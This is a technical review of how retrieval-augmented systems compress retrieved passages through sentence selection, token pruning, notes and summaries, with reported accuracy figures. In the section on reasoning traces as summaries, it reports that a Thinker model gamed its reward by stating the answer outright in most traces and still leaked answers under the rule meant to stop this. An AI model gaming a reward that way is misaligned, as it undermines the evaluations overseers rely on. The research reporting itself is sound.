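Answer match worked best for short factual questions, and probability gain worked best for fact-checking. For the claim that people began to domesticate horses around 2000 BC, word overlap selected a sentence about chariot burials from that date, while probability gain selected the sentence that dates domestication to about 3500 BC.

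All three methods need the right answer, which a system in use does not have. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a model to reproduce the chosen sentence when given the question and the passages. The model reads all the passages together and can leave its output empty. However, it writes its output token by token, and nothing forces it to copy the sentence exactly.

EXIT does copy exactly. Hwang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to reply "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a sentence is useful for answering the question. The prompt includes the whole passage that the sentence comes from. The score is

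r = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75, and the program keeps the sentence because the threshold is 0.5. If no sentence reaches the threshold, it keeps nothing.

The training labels came from HotpotQA, whose annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer. Half of the 427,000 training sentences were necessary, a quarter were other sentences from the same passages, and a quarter were unrelated to the question. With EXIT, exact match on HotpotQA was 31.6%. This fell to 30.4% when the model scored sentences without their passage, and to 30.2% when the program always kept four sentences instead of using a threshold.

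Few collections have human labels like these, so Chirkova and colleagues generated labels automatically. They gave Llama 3 8B a question and a passage with numbered sentences, and prompted it to cite every sentence it used in its answer. The cited sentences became the positive examples for training Provence, which is based on DeBERTa, a much smaller model. Provence reads the question with one whole passage and gives each token a probability of being useful. It keeps a sentence if more than half of the sentence's tokens pass a threshold. It can keep any number of sentences, including none, although the title always stayed in the researchers' tests.

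Reading one passage at a time works poorly when facts in different passages depend on each other. Suppose the question is who was mayor when the Harwick line opened, and one passage lists the mayors and their dates without mentioning trams. A model reading that passage cannot tell which mayor is relevant unless it also has Passage A, which says the line opened in March 2001.

AttnComp reads all the passages together, but it keeps or drops whole passages, not sentences. Luo, Cao and Luo (2025), in *AttnComp*, noticed that some attention components in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B already concentrate on relevant text. They use the first 13 layers of that model and train one further layer. The system then works as follows:

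1. It puts an instruction in front of the passages and measures how much attention the question's tokens give to the instruction and to each passage. These shares add up to one.
2. It starts a running total with the instruction's share.
3. It adds passages in order of attention until the total reaches 0.95 or the next passage has a share below 0.01.

For example, if the instruction gets 0.10 of the attention, Passage A 0.70, Passage C 0.17 and Passage B 0.03, the instruction and Passages A and C total 0.97, so the system drops Passage B. Training teaches the model to direct attention to the instruction when no passage is relevant, and if the instruction gets 0.96, the system keeps no passages. In tests with 100 passages, it kept between 0 and 23.

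To create training labels, Luo and colleagues ran an untrained version several times with the passages in different orders, and labelled a passage relevant if it was selected every time. They kept a set of labels only if a language model could answer correctly from the passages labelled relevant. They also added examples in which every passage was irrelevant.

A high share of attention on the instruction is also a sign of weak evidence. Luo and colleagues define confidence as one minus that share. On HotpotQA, answers with confidence below 0.1 had an average F1 of 0.13, while those above 0.9 averaged 0.91. Across individual answers, though, the correlation between confidence and F1 was only 0.35.

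The newest of these systems, EnComp, scores a sentence by how much the passage would lose without it. Do, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *EnComp*, train a model to estimate how well a passage P answers a question q, written z(q, P). The value of sentence sᵢ is then the drop when they remove it:

Δᵢ = z(q, P) − z(q, P without sᵢ)

If a passage scores 2.0 in full and −1.0 without the sentence about March 2001, that sentence's value is the drop in score, 3.0. Rescoring the passage without each sentence in turn would be slow in use, so the model learns to predict all the drops from one reading of the full passage. The program first discards passages that seem to contain no evidence, then keeps the most valuable sentences from the rest. If it discards every passage, it keeps no sentences.

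This measure could undervalue repeated evidence. If two sentences in a passage both give the opening date, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant. EnComp's training also teaches the model to rank sentences that HotpotQA's annotators marked as necessary above the rest, which should reduce this problem.

### Reported results

The table shows each system's results in its own developers' tests. The tests use different questions, readers and scoring, so scores are comparable only within a row. The last column gives the total time per question, including the reader, unless otherwise noted.

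| System | Reader and passages supplied | Accuracy with raw context | Accuracy with selected text | Share of text kept | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FILCO | FLAN-T5 3B, 5 passages | 47.6% | 61.8% | 36–56% | Not reported |
| EXIT | Llama 3.1 8B, 5 passages | 34.4% | 37.9% | About 31% | 0.8 s, down from 1.0 s |
| Provence | Llama 2 7B, 5 passages | 69.7% | 69.1% | 39% | 0.5 s for selection alone |
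| AttnComp | Llama 3.1 8B, 100 passages | 42.3% | 44.2% | 6% (17×) | 1.1 s, down from 2.2 s |
| EnComp | Llama 3.1 8B, 20 passages | 32.5% | 32.8% | 16% | 0.045 s for selection alone |

FILCO's result is for Natural Questions only, and the share of text it kept comes from tests with a single passage. On the five other tasks, FILCO gained between 1.2 and 3.8 points. Wang and colleagues trained a separate reader for each kind of input, so a developer who adds a filter to an existing reader may see a different gain.

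Provence removed about three-fifths of the text and barely changed average accuracy. With a stricter threshold, it removed three-quarters and scored 69.9%. Results varied by subject. With the looser threshold, accuracy rose 1.5 points on one set of Wikipedia questions but fell 3.1 points on questions about course syllabuses. The selection step adds almost no time when it runs inside the reranker, which has to read each passage anyway.

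Selecting evidence with EXIT and then reading it takes about three times as much computation as reading the raw passages, because EXIT processes the passage again for every sentence. It is still slightly faster, because these calculations run in parallel, whereas the reader model has to write its answer one token at a time.

A simpler alternative to AttnComp is to give the reader fewer passages. With the retriever's top ten, the reader scored 41.4%, less than a point below its score with all 100. With the top five, which are about as long as AttnComp's selections, it scored 39.6%, 4.6 points lower than with AttnComp. AttnComp's gains over raw context came almost entirely from questions that require several facts. On Natural Questions, it scored 0.9 points lower than raw context.

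Four of the five systems scored higher than raw context in their developers' own tests, but these gains did not appear in tests by rival developers. When Do and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 20 passages, it averaged 32.5% with raw context, 31.4% with AttnComp, 30.9% with Provence and 30.1% with EXIT. Luo and colleagues also found that Provence scored lower than raw context, at 39.2% compared with 42.3%.

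The studies disagree partly on how well the reader does without a compressor. EXIT's largest gain was on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require several facts, where it raised exact match from 16.1% to 24.2%. With the same retriever, reader and number of passages, Do and colleagues measured 23.5% with raw context and 20.7% with EXIT. The instructions to the reader may explain some of this difference. Hwang and colleagues told it not to use prior knowledge, while Do and colleagues warned it that the context might be insufficient. An apparent gain from compression can therefore depend on a weak result for raw context, so independent comparisons are important.

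These tests also measured correct answers, not unsupported claims, so they do not show whether the readers invented less.

### Pruning tokens

Token pruning shortens text by dropping words inside sentences. The best-known tools are the LLMLingua family. The original LLMLingua uses a language model to estimate how predictable each token is and removes the most predictable ones, on the theory that a reader doesn't need them. LLMLingua-2 uses a small model trained to recognise redundant tokens. Of the three versions, only LongLLMLingua takes the question into account.

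Removing articles and prepositions is often safe, but removing some short words or single digits can change the meaning. When Chirkova and colleagues ran LongLLMLingua on a passage about the Tower of London's reputation as a prison, it dropped the "not" from "had not always been the case". It also changed "16th century" to "6th century" and 1687 to 167. The same kind of error could reverse the meaning of "the Harwick line did not open in 1998".

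Accuracy fell as pruning became heavier. On Natural Questions, Chirkova and colleagues measured these results with Llama 2 7B, which scored 71.8% with raw context:

| Method | Share of text removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLMLingua-2 | 25% | 70.3% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 45% | 67.5% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 74% | 59.5% |
| LongLLMLingua | 29% | 71.3% |
| LongLLMLingua | 48% | 68.5% |
| LongLLMLingua | 69% | 61.3% |
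| Provence, strict threshold | 76% | 72.6% |

LongLLMLingua took almost 4 seconds per question to prune five passages, compared with about 0.8 seconds for LLMLingua-2 and 0.5 for Provence.

These measurements come from a competitor, and others are more favourable to LongLLMLingua. Hwang and colleagues found that it slightly raised average exact match, from 34.4% to 34.8% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 38.8% to 40.3% with the 70B version. With the 8B model, total time fell from 1.0 to 0.9 seconds. Token pruning and sentence selection remove different things, so a developer could also combine them.

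### Copying out the evidence before answering

The model that answers the question can also select its own evidence. Du and colleagues, whose padding experiments showed that small models solve problems less well in long prompts, tested this as a remedy. They first asked the model to copy out everything relevant from the long text, then had it answer from a new prompt containing only the copy and the question.

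The table shows the accuracy of Mistral 7B on school arithmetic problems with essays as filler:

| Tokens of filler | Answering directly | Copying first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

When the prompt had the most filler, copying first raised accuracy by 31.2 points. This supports the second premise of the case for summarising, that a reader makes fewer errors when the same evidence is in a shorter text. But copying also raised accuracy by 5.6 points when there was no filler to remove, so not all of the gain comes from a shorter prompt, and restating the problem may itself help.

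Copying the evidence first helped GPT-4o less. Du and colleagues tested it on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-input benchmark in which the model has to find the answer among many documents. On one task, copying first raised accuracy from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens, the largest gain at any length. At 128,000 tokens, the gain was 2.2 points on that task and zero on the other.

Du and colleagues state that the method requires perfect retrieval, meaning that the model must find and copy all the relevant text. An arithmetic problem is easy to pick out from the essays around it, but a passage about the right tram line is harder to distinguish from one about a neighbouring line. The researchers excluded open models from their RULER results because retrieval failures made those models score lower with the method than when answering directly. The small models that lose most from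 long prompts may therefore be the least able to use the method on realistic documents.

A model that copies out the evidence before answering still has to read the whole long prompt once. Because the model generates the copy, it can also change a date or add a sentence. A program can catch this with little computation by checking that every copied sentence appears in the source.

### What extraction leaves open

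Extraction nearly guarantees the fourth premise, that the compressor adds nothing false. A program that copies whole sentences adds no new wording, and a developer can match each sentence to its place in the source. But a copied sentence can take on a false meaning when the noun its pronoun refers to is left out, as in the tram example. And an exact copy of Passage C still gives the wrong date.

The third premise, that the compressor keeps the evidence, remains open. Even a capable model can miss relevant sentences. Hwang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, without training it for the task, to label sentences from HotpotQA as relevant or irrelevant. It rejected 97% of the irrelevant sentences but recognised only 54% of the relevant ones.

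Removing evidence does more harm when the reader model could have found it in the raw text. With GPT-4o as the reader on 2WikiMultihopQA, EXIT raised exact match from 31.2% to 31.8% with five passages but lowered it from 40.0% to 35.6% with 20. The extra passages helped GPT-4o, but EXIT kept only 11% of the text and evidently removed some useful evidence. Do and colleagues tested the newer Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini only with compressed text, so their results do not show whether those models would have done better with the raw passages.

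Lowering the threshold keeps more of the evidence but also lets more distractors through, and the filtering experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that even a few distractors can undo much of the benefit.

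## Rewriting evidence as notes or a summary

Extraction can leave the reader with "It carried passengers from March 2001" and no way to tell which line "it" is. In abstractive compression, the model writes its own summary, so it can write "The Harwick line carried passengers from March 2001" instead. It can also combine facts from different passages or point out that two passages disagree. However, any sentence the model writes can contain a new mistake.

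### Two separate choices

A developer has to choose whether the model sees the question when it writes the summary. If it doesn't, the system can summarise each document once and reuse the summary for every question. However, *Thinking as Compression* (2026), which uses a model's reasoning as the summary, points out that such methods may miss details that matter only for a specific question. If the model does see the question, the summary is better targeted, but the system needs a new one for each question.

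The developer also has to choose whether the summary replaces the raw context or goes beside it. Suppose the retriever returns Passages A and B, and the question is when the Harwick line opened to passengers:

| Summary | Question in view? | Reader gets only the summary | Reader also gets the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harwick and a neighbouring town have tram lines from around the turn of the century." | No | No exact date, so it should abstain | It can find March 2001 in Passage A |
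| "The Harwick line carried passengers from March 2001." | Yes | It answers "March 2001" | It probably answers "March 2001", but Passage B can still distract it |
| "The Harwick line opened in 1998." (a mistake) | Yes | It answers "1998" | It may notice the mistake |

Keeping the passages lets the reader check the summary against them, but it makes the prompt longer. If notes still improve the answers, the improvement cannot come from giving the reader less to read.

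*MRAG* (2024) has a model summarise the top passages with the question in view, but uses the summaries only to rank those passages. The reader model gets the original text, so mistakes in the summaries do not reach it directly, but a summary with a wrong date can still move an irrelevant passage up the ranking.

### Training a compressor on the reader's answers

In *RECOMP*, Xu, Shi and Choi (2023) trained two compressors to produce text that helps a reader model. The extractive one embeds the question and each sentence, then keeps the one or two sentences that best match the question. In its training examples, a sentence counts as useful if it leads the reader model to the right answer.

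They trained the abstractive compressor as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 summarises the top five passages with the question in view.
2. The reader attempts the task once with the summary and once with no retrieved text.
3. If the summary makes the result worse, the training target becomes an empty text. For question answering, the researchers also filtered out examples in which the summary brought no improvement.
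4. A much smaller model, with 775 million parameters, learns to write the remaining summaries and to return nothing where the target is empty.

The reader model then receives only the question and the summary, or the question alone if the summary is empty. Between 4% and 24% of the training examples had an empty target, depending on the task.

This compressor returns an empty text when the reader is likely to do better without the passages, even if they contain evidence. This can happen when the reader has memorised the answer. If it has memorised "March 2001" and Passage B would mislead it, an empty text leads to the right date, but that answer is a correct hallucination.

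These are the exact-match scores with Flan-UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, as the reader:

| Text given to the reader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 49.3% | 17.8% |
| Five raw passages | 39.4% | 62.4% | 32.8% |
| GPT-3.5 summary | 37.1% | 62.0% | 31.6% |
| Summary from the trained compressor | 37.0% | 58.7% | 28.2% |
| Sentences from the trained compressor | 36.6% | 59.0% | 30.4% |

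The trained compressors kept only 5–11% of the text, so they made reading much cheaper. But every compressed version scored below the raw passages.

To find out how much better a compressor could do, Xu and colleagues used the known answers to pick the single most helpful sentence for each question. On Natural Questions, this raised exact match to 60.2%, yet only 34% of the chosen sentences contained the right answer. So for at least a quarter of all questions, the reader model answered correctly when given a sentence that lacked the answer. A compressor trained only on whether its text helps may learn to prompt the right answer without providing evidence for it.

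Xu and colleagues also measured how often the reader copied its answer from a text that did not contain the right one. The last column multiplies this rate by the share of texts that lacked the right answer:

| Text given to the reader | Contained the right answer | Reader copied from the text when the right answer was missing | Such copying as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five raw passages | 57% | 81% | 35% |
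| GPT-3.5 summary | 45% | 85% | 47% |
| Summary from the trained compressor | 34% | 39% | 26% |

The GPT-3.5 summaries made this kind of error more common. Xu and colleagues suggest that a summary written for a question tends to include sentences that look like answers, such as "The tram line opened in 1999" for Passage B.

The trained compressor reduced such copying, partly because it sometimes returned an empty summary, which left the reader nothing to copy. But when the reader did not copy, it may have answered from memory instead of abstaining. The compressor's training also did not reward faithfulness to the passages. Xu and colleagues checked 30 of its summaries for each question set and found that the passages fully supported only 67–83% of them.

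### Summarising in batches and comparing candidates

*CompAct* (2024) splits the passages into batches, for example of five, and updates a running summary after each batch. The model writes each new summary from the question, the current batch and the previous summary. It stops when the summary contains the evidence needed to answer, and the reader model gets that summary instead of the passages.

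This can connect facts that a compressor would miss if it read each passage alone. If the first batch gives the opening date of the Harwick line, the model can pick the right entry from a list of mayors in the next batch. If the list comes first, the model may drop that entry before it reaches the date. Stopping early is also risky when sources disagree, because a system that finds Passage C in the first batch could stop at "2003" and never read Passage A.

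SuRe (2024) writes a summary supporting each candidate answer and compares the summaries. *Efficient Dynamic Clustering-Based Document Compression for Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as generating and selecting the best answer by summarising multiple responses. For Passages A and C, one summary would support March 2001 and the other 2003, so the conflict would be visible when the model chose between them. The approach is less suited to missing evidence. If the only passage is B, a summary supporting "1999" might leave out that the date belongs to another line.

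Li and colleagues' system groups similar passages before summarising them, so that the model reads repeated information together. The first group has three passages, and each later group can be twice as large as the one before, up to 20 passages. The researchers prompt the model to extract only verifiable information, avoid inferences and write "No content to extract" if nothing is relevant. If the summaries are poor, the system uses the original passages instead.

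Grouping and compressing the passages raised GPT-3.5's F1 on Musique questions from 75.3 to 83.6, averaged over tests with 5 to 100 passages. GPT-4o-mini gained only 1.5 points, and on 2WikiMultihopQA it scored slightly lower than with raw context (73.9 compared with 74.7). Compressing the passages without grouping them did worse, at 69.3.

Their test of irrelevant text is hard to interpret. With GPT-3.5 and 100 passages per Musique question, the system scored 84.7 with no added noise and 84.5 when every passage was supposed to be noise. Either the model could already answer most of these questions, or some of the "noise" contained useful evidence.

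### Notes on each passage

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Note*, had the reader write its own notes. It receives the question and the raw passages, writes a note on each passage and then gives its answer. The notes take one of three forms:

- If the passage answers the question, the note gives the answer.
- If the passage only provides useful background, the model combines it with what it learned in training to work out an answer.
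- If the passages are irrelevant, the notes record this, and the model answers from memory or replies "unknown".

A note on Passage B might read "This gives the opening date of a neighbouring line, not the Harwick line". The passages stay in the prompt, so the reader has both the passages and its notes when it answers.

Researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on example notes that GPT-4 wrote for 10,000 questions. For comparison, they trained another copy to answer directly from the passages. With ordinary search results, the model trained on notes averaged 50.5% exact match over three question sets, compared with 48.5% for the other copy.

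GPT-4's score rose from 63.1% to 65.7% when it was prompted to write notes on each passage. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised it to 64.4%, so about half of the gain did not require the notes.

#### When every passage is irrelevant

The researchers then varied the share of irrelevant passages. They used only questions for which the retriever had found at least one relevant passage, and built sets that ranged from entirely relevant to entirely irrelevant. These are the average exact-match scores for Llama 2 7B:

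| Irrelevant passages | Without notes | With notes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 63.0% | 65.7% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 61.2% | 63.3% | 2.1 |
| 60% | 59.0% | 61.2% | 2.2 |
| 80% | 54.5% | 57.7% | 3.2 |
| 100% | 39.7% | 47.7% | 7.9 |

The gain from notes stays at 2 to 3 points from no noise, where every passage is relevant, to 80% noise, and jumps only when there is no evidence at all. If notes helped mainly by filtering out noise, the gain should grow steadily as noise increases.

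Notes recovered most of the lost accuracy but not all of it. Even with notes, the model scored lower when every passage was irrelevant (47.7%) than when it had no passages (50.3%). Since none of these passages was relevant, the extra correct answers must have come largely from memory, which makes them correct hallucinations. The scores do not measure how often the model replied "unknown".

#### When the model should not know the answer

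A further test measured abstention on RealTimeQA news questions dated after May 2023, which were too recent for Llama 2's training data. Some were still answerable because the facts had not changed.

With passages from the retriever, the model declined to answer only 6.1% of the questions without notes, and more than twice that share with notes. The paper's abstract reports a larger gain of 10.5 points, from 7.2% to 17.7%, but that test used random passages.

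With notes, about 71% of the responses to the questions with retrieved passages were still neither abstentions nor exact matches, compared with about 78% without notes. Exact match is strict, so some of these answers may have been acceptable, but the notes clearly did not stop this small model from guessing.

#### The cost of notes

Writing notes increased the average time per question from 0.6 to 12 seconds. To avoid this delay, Yu and colleagues taught another version to write notes for half of its training and to answer directly for the other half. In use, it answered directly and took 0.6 seconds. It was slightly less accurate than the version that wrote notes, but consistently more accurate than the model never trained to write them.

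Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the model learns in training, because a model that writes no notes cannot benefit from rereading them and still reads the full passages.

### Rewarding notes that support the right answer

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EviNote-RAG*, applied note-taking to a model that decides when to search. After a search, the model, Qwen2.5 7B, can write a short note that marks key information with an asterisk and uncertain information with a minus sign. It can then answer or search again, up to five searches. The retrieved text stays in its context, so the notes supplement the passages.

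The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries different responses and learns from their scores. A small entailment model checks whether the last note supports a statement such as "March 2001 is the answer to the question". If e is the entailment model's confidence, from 0 to 1, the reward is:

- 1 + e if the answer is right and the output has the required format
- 0.1 + e if the answer is wrong but the output and its notes follow the format
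- 0 otherwise

Suppose a note contains "The Harwick line carried passengers from March 2001", and e is 0.9. The model earns 1.9 for a correct answer and 1.0 for answering "1998". If the note mentions only the end of construction, e might be 0.1, and the model earns 0.2 for answering "1998". This difference teaches the model to write useful notes even before it reliably answers correctly.

However, the entailment model compares the note only with the right answer, not with the passages. If the search returns only Passage B and the model writes "The Harwick line opened in March 2001" from memory, the note gets the same reward as one taken from Passage A. The reward therefore encourages notes that are sufficient for the right answer, whether or not they are faithful to the sources.

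Dai and colleagues tested each part of the design on seven question sets. The baseline is Search-R1, a similar system without notes. The table gives simple averages over the seven sets:

| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| No notes | 45.7 |
| Plain summary required after every search | 43.6 |
| Plain summary optional | 51.8 |
| Optional notes with marks for key and uncertain information | 52.8 |
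| The same notes with the entailment reward | 54.4 |

Optional plain summaries account for 6.1 of the 8.7 points gained, the marks for 1.0, and the entailment reward for 1.6. The entailment reward raises the score by 8.8 points on Bamboogle but lowers it by 3.3 on PopQA.

Requiring a summary after every search lowered F1 on five of the seven sets. Dai and colleagues think this version was harder to train because the model received no reward if it left out a summary, even when its answer was right, so the extra summaries themselves may not have misled the model. Training without notes became unstable at around epoch 80, while the full system's training stayed stable, so part of the gain from notes may come from steadier training. In a further test, changing only the prompt to ask for a summary or a selection of evidence did not affect performance.

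In one of their examples, the question was who wrote "Knockin' on Heaven's Door". The baseline answered Guns N' Roses because a retrieved passage repeatedly linked the song to the band. The model with notes picked out the writing credit and answered Bob Dylan.

### Separate agents for summarising, extracting and reasoning

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MASS-RAG*, split the work between several copies of a model, each with different instructions and no extra training:

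1. A summariser writes a short summary of the passages for the question.
2. An extractor copies out the sentences that support an answer.
3. A reasoner explains how the evidence fits together.
4. An answering agent gives one candidate answer from each of these three texts.
5. A synthesis agent compares the three candidates and writes the final answer.

The synthesis agent sees the question and the candidates, but not the passages or the texts the candidates are based on. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers leave out the answering agent, and the synthesis agent reads the three texts directly.

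This design handles missing evidence poorly. The summariser writes something even if the passages contain no full answer, and the answering agent gives its best guess instead of refusing. If the retriever finds only Passage B, all three candidate answers could be "1999". The synthesis agent would see them agree and have no passage to check them against.

With ten passages, Llama 3 8B improved from 73.1% with raw context to 76.7% on TriviaQA, and from 61.8% to 64.2% on PopQA. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, its score rose from 55.6% to 78.7%. The newer Qwen3 8B, which already scored 86.4% on ARC-Challenge with raw context, gained only 0.9 points.

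Xiao and colleagues also scored the output of each agent separately:

| Output | TriviaQA, Llama 3 | PopQA, Llama 3 | TriviaQA, Mistral | PopQA, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | 73.7% | 65.7% | 73.8% | 61.2% |
| Extractor | 68.1% | 61.5% | 66.9% | 57.8% |
| Reasoner | 72.8% | 63.0% | 71.9% | 62.4% |
| Final answer | 76.7% | 64.2% | 73.6% | 60.9% |

In three of the four columns, at least one agent's text scored higher than the final answer. The comparison favours the longer texts because a summary can contain several possible answers without choosing between them, so Xiao and colleagues treat these scores as an approximate upper limit on what the system could answer. The synthesis agent often failed to reach that limit, so combining the evidence also causes errors.

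The answering agent helped in some tests and hurt in others. On PopQA, it raised Llama 3's accuracy from 62.6% to 64.2% but lowered Mistral's from 61.9% to 60.9%. On ASQA, whose ambiguous questions need long answers that cover several facts, both models did better without it. Settling on a single candidate too early can discard details that a complete answer needs.

### Using a reasoning trace as the summary

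Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Thinking as Compression* treats this reasoning as the compressed text. One model, the Thinker, reads the question and the raw context and writes a reasoning trace. A second model, the Answerer, gets only the question and the trace.

Simply prompting Qwen3 8B to do this already worked better than most of the compressors in the comparison, but the traces were often too long. The researchers therefore trained the Thinker by reinforcement learning, with the reward

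R = H × (0.05F + 0.95UB)

F is 1 if the trace has the right format and 0 otherwise. U is the higher of the Answerer's exact-match and F1 scores. B is 1 if the trace is within the length limit and falls to 0 as the trace goes further over it. H is 0 if a rule detects a shortcut, such as stating the answer outright, and 1 otherwise.

If a trace within the limit leads the Answerer to write "in March 2001", the exact-match score is 0 and F1 is 0.8, so the reward is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.81. A trace that only states "The answer is March 2001" should get a reward of 0.

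The table shows exact match with Llama 3.1 8B as the Answerer. The limit for the traces was a quarter of the original length, which the paper calls 4× compression:

| Text given to the Answerer | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 14.6% | 17.9% | 2.5% |
| Raw context | 43.3% | 44.8% | 55.3% | 30.6% |
| Sentences selected by Provence | 38.6% | 32.5% | 44.8% | 17.9% |
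| Reasoning trace | 53.1% | 69.3% | 59.4% | 46.7% |

These gains are much larger than those from RECOMP's summaries, and halving the length limit barely changed the average. But with Qwen3 8B, exact match on Natural Questions fell from 46.4% with raw context to 36.5% with the trace. The Thinker was also trained on 3,000 questions from these four collections, while the Answerer was not, so some of the improvement may come from training on this kind of question.

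The researchers then removed parts of the reward, with the length limit set at an eighth of the original:

| Reward used in training | Exact match | Trace length as a share of the original | Traces that broke the shortcut rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 51.8% | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| Without the Answerer's score | 30.3% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Without the length limit | 58.3% | 36.2% | 2.0% |
| Without the shortcut rule | 61.7% | 10.3% | 71.7% |

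Accuracy falls by more than 20 points without the Answerer's score. The last row matters most for hallucination. When the Thinker could take shortcuts, it did so in 72% of its traces, often giving just the answer as its "summary", and exact match rose by about 10 points.

The shortcut rule makes this less obvious but does not fully prevent it. Asked when a woman called Gina launched an advertising campaign, the trained Thinker wrote that the campaign was first mentioned on 29 January 2023, which is the answer. Its traces also worked almost equally well with different Answerers. Given the same traces from Qwen3 8B, three Answerers with 8 to 30 billion parameters averaged between 49.6% and 53.0% exact match.

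The Thinker therefore seems to do much of the work of answering, and the Answerer largely repeats its conclusion.

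## Accuracy with and without the intermediate step

Developers and their rivals often get different results for the same compressor, partly because their test conditions differ. A fairer test gives the same readers the same questions twice, once with the raw context and once with a fixed compressed version of it.

### One compressed text for many readers

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, ran this test on five question sets with 8 to 20 readers, ranging from open models with 7 billion parameters to commercial models such as GPT-4.1-mini. They stored one compressed text per question and gave it to every reader. Storing the text matters because a model may summarise the same passages differently each time. When they ran one summariser three times on 500 questions, all three summaries were identical for only 77% of the questions.

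The table shows how average accuracy changed when the compressed text replaced the raw context. Accuracy is measured by exact match, except on LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, where a language model judged the answers. SIEVE is another compressor, and "summary" refers to a summary written by a general-purpose model.

| Question set | Raw input | Compressed text | Readers | Change in points |
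|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | First 8 of up to 20 paragraphs | Summary of up to 20 paragraphs | 10 | +18.4 |
| HotpotQA | 10 paragraphs | Summary | 9 | +13.6 |
| HotpotQA | 10 paragraphs | RECOMP, extractive | 20 | +7.4 |
| LongMemEval | 20 search results | SIEVE | 15 | +5.8 |
| LongMemEval | 20 search results | Summary | 15 | +4.2 |
| HotpotQA | 10 paragraphs | EXIT | 20 | +1.7 |
| NQ-Open | One stored set of passages | RECOMP, with raw text as a fallback | 9 | +1.4 |
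| HotpotQA | 10 paragraphs | RECOMP, abstractive | 11 | −0.2 |
| TriviaQA | 20 search results | Summary | 13 | −0.4 |
| NQ-Open | One stored set of passages | EXIT | 8 | −1.9 |
| NQ-Open | One stored set of passages | Summary | 20 | −1.9 |
| NQ-Open | One stored set of passages | Provence | 20 | −2.3 |
| NQ-Open | One stored set of passages | RECOMP, top five passages | 20 | −2.7 |

With summarising first, accuracy rose in seven of the 13 comparisons and fell in six. The largest gain, on MuSiQue, is the least informative, because the summariser could use up to 20 paragraphs while the raw reader got only the first eight. About 90% of the paragraphs are distractors. If the paragraphs are in random order and a question needs two of the 20, the chance that both are in the first eight is only about 15% (8/20 × 7/19). The raw reader therefore probably lacked some of the evidence it needed for most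 questions, which would help explain why a larger panel of 15 readers averaged only 9.1% on the raw input.

In a later check, Panthi and Abdelfattah gave three readers all the MuSiQue paragraphs and found that summaries still narrowed the gap between better and worse readers. The check doesn't show how much of the 18.4-point gain would remain if every reader had the same evidence as the summariser.

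HotpotQA is a fairer test because the raw reader had all ten paragraphs and the compressors had no other text. The extractive version of RECOMP still raised accuracy by 7.4 points, although its developers had trained it on HotpotQA, an advantage it would not have on a company's own files. The gains on HotpotQA are not strictly comparable because they were measured with different groups of readers.

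On NQ-Open, all four methods without a raw-text fallback lowered accuracy. The losses were small, with an average reader answering about six to nine fewer of the 323 questions correctly, and the four results are not independent because they share questions and many of the readers. But AttnComp also had a small loss on Natural Questions, the dataset NQ-Open comes from. When a question needs only one fact, a compressor has little to combine and can still drop that fact.

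### Weaker readers gain more

The effect varies widely between readers, which the averages don't show. With RECOMP on HotpotQA, the reader that scored lowest on raw context gained 23.8 points, while the one that scored highest lost 0.2. The gap between them shrank from 31.8 points to 7.8.

Picking the best and worst readers exaggerates such an effect, because the worst reader scores low partly by chance and would tend to do better on a second try. To correct for this, Panthi and Abdelfattah chose the two readers using half of the questions and measured them on the other half. About 24% of the gap remained, almost the same share as before. The pattern also held across the whole panel of readers.

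There are two plausible reasons why compression narrows the gap between the best and worst readers. Weaker readers lose more to distractors, so they have more to gain from a cleaner text. And once every reader works from the same short text, even the best readers depend on what the compressor kept. Compressors differ in how much they narrow the gap. EXIT, which raised average accuracy on HotpotQA by only 1.7 points, left 84% of it.

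Newer models also gained less. On LongMemEval, SIEVE raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points across the original 20 readers. Among four readers tested later, Qwen3.6 27B gained 3.6 points, GLM-5.1 gained 1.6, MiMo-v2.5 gained 0.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 0.6.

A compressor chosen for an older reader may not help a newer one, or may hide how much better the newer one is. Of the pairs of readers that differed significantly on HotpotQA with raw context, only 42% still differed significantly in the same direction with compressed text.

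### Rescue and damage

An average change of +7.4 points can be the net result of compression correcting some answers and making others wrong. With RECOMP on HotpotQA, Panthi and Abdelfattah found that compression corrected 19.1% of all answers and made 35.7% of those that had been right wrong.

The two percentages have different bases, so subtracting one from the other gives nothing useful. The damage rate first has to be multiplied by raw accuracy:

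net change = rescue share − damage rate × raw accuracy

Raw accuracy on HotpotQA averaged 33.0%, so the calculated gain is 19.1 − 0.357 × 33.0 = +7.3 points, which matches the measured 7.4 apart from rounding. On MuSiQue, where 22.9% were rescued and 33.8% damaged, the same calculation for the 15-reader panel gives 22.9 − 0.338 × 9.1 = +19.8 points. The damage rates on the two question sets are nearly equal, but raw accuracy on MuSiQue was only 9.1%, so there were few right answers to damage.

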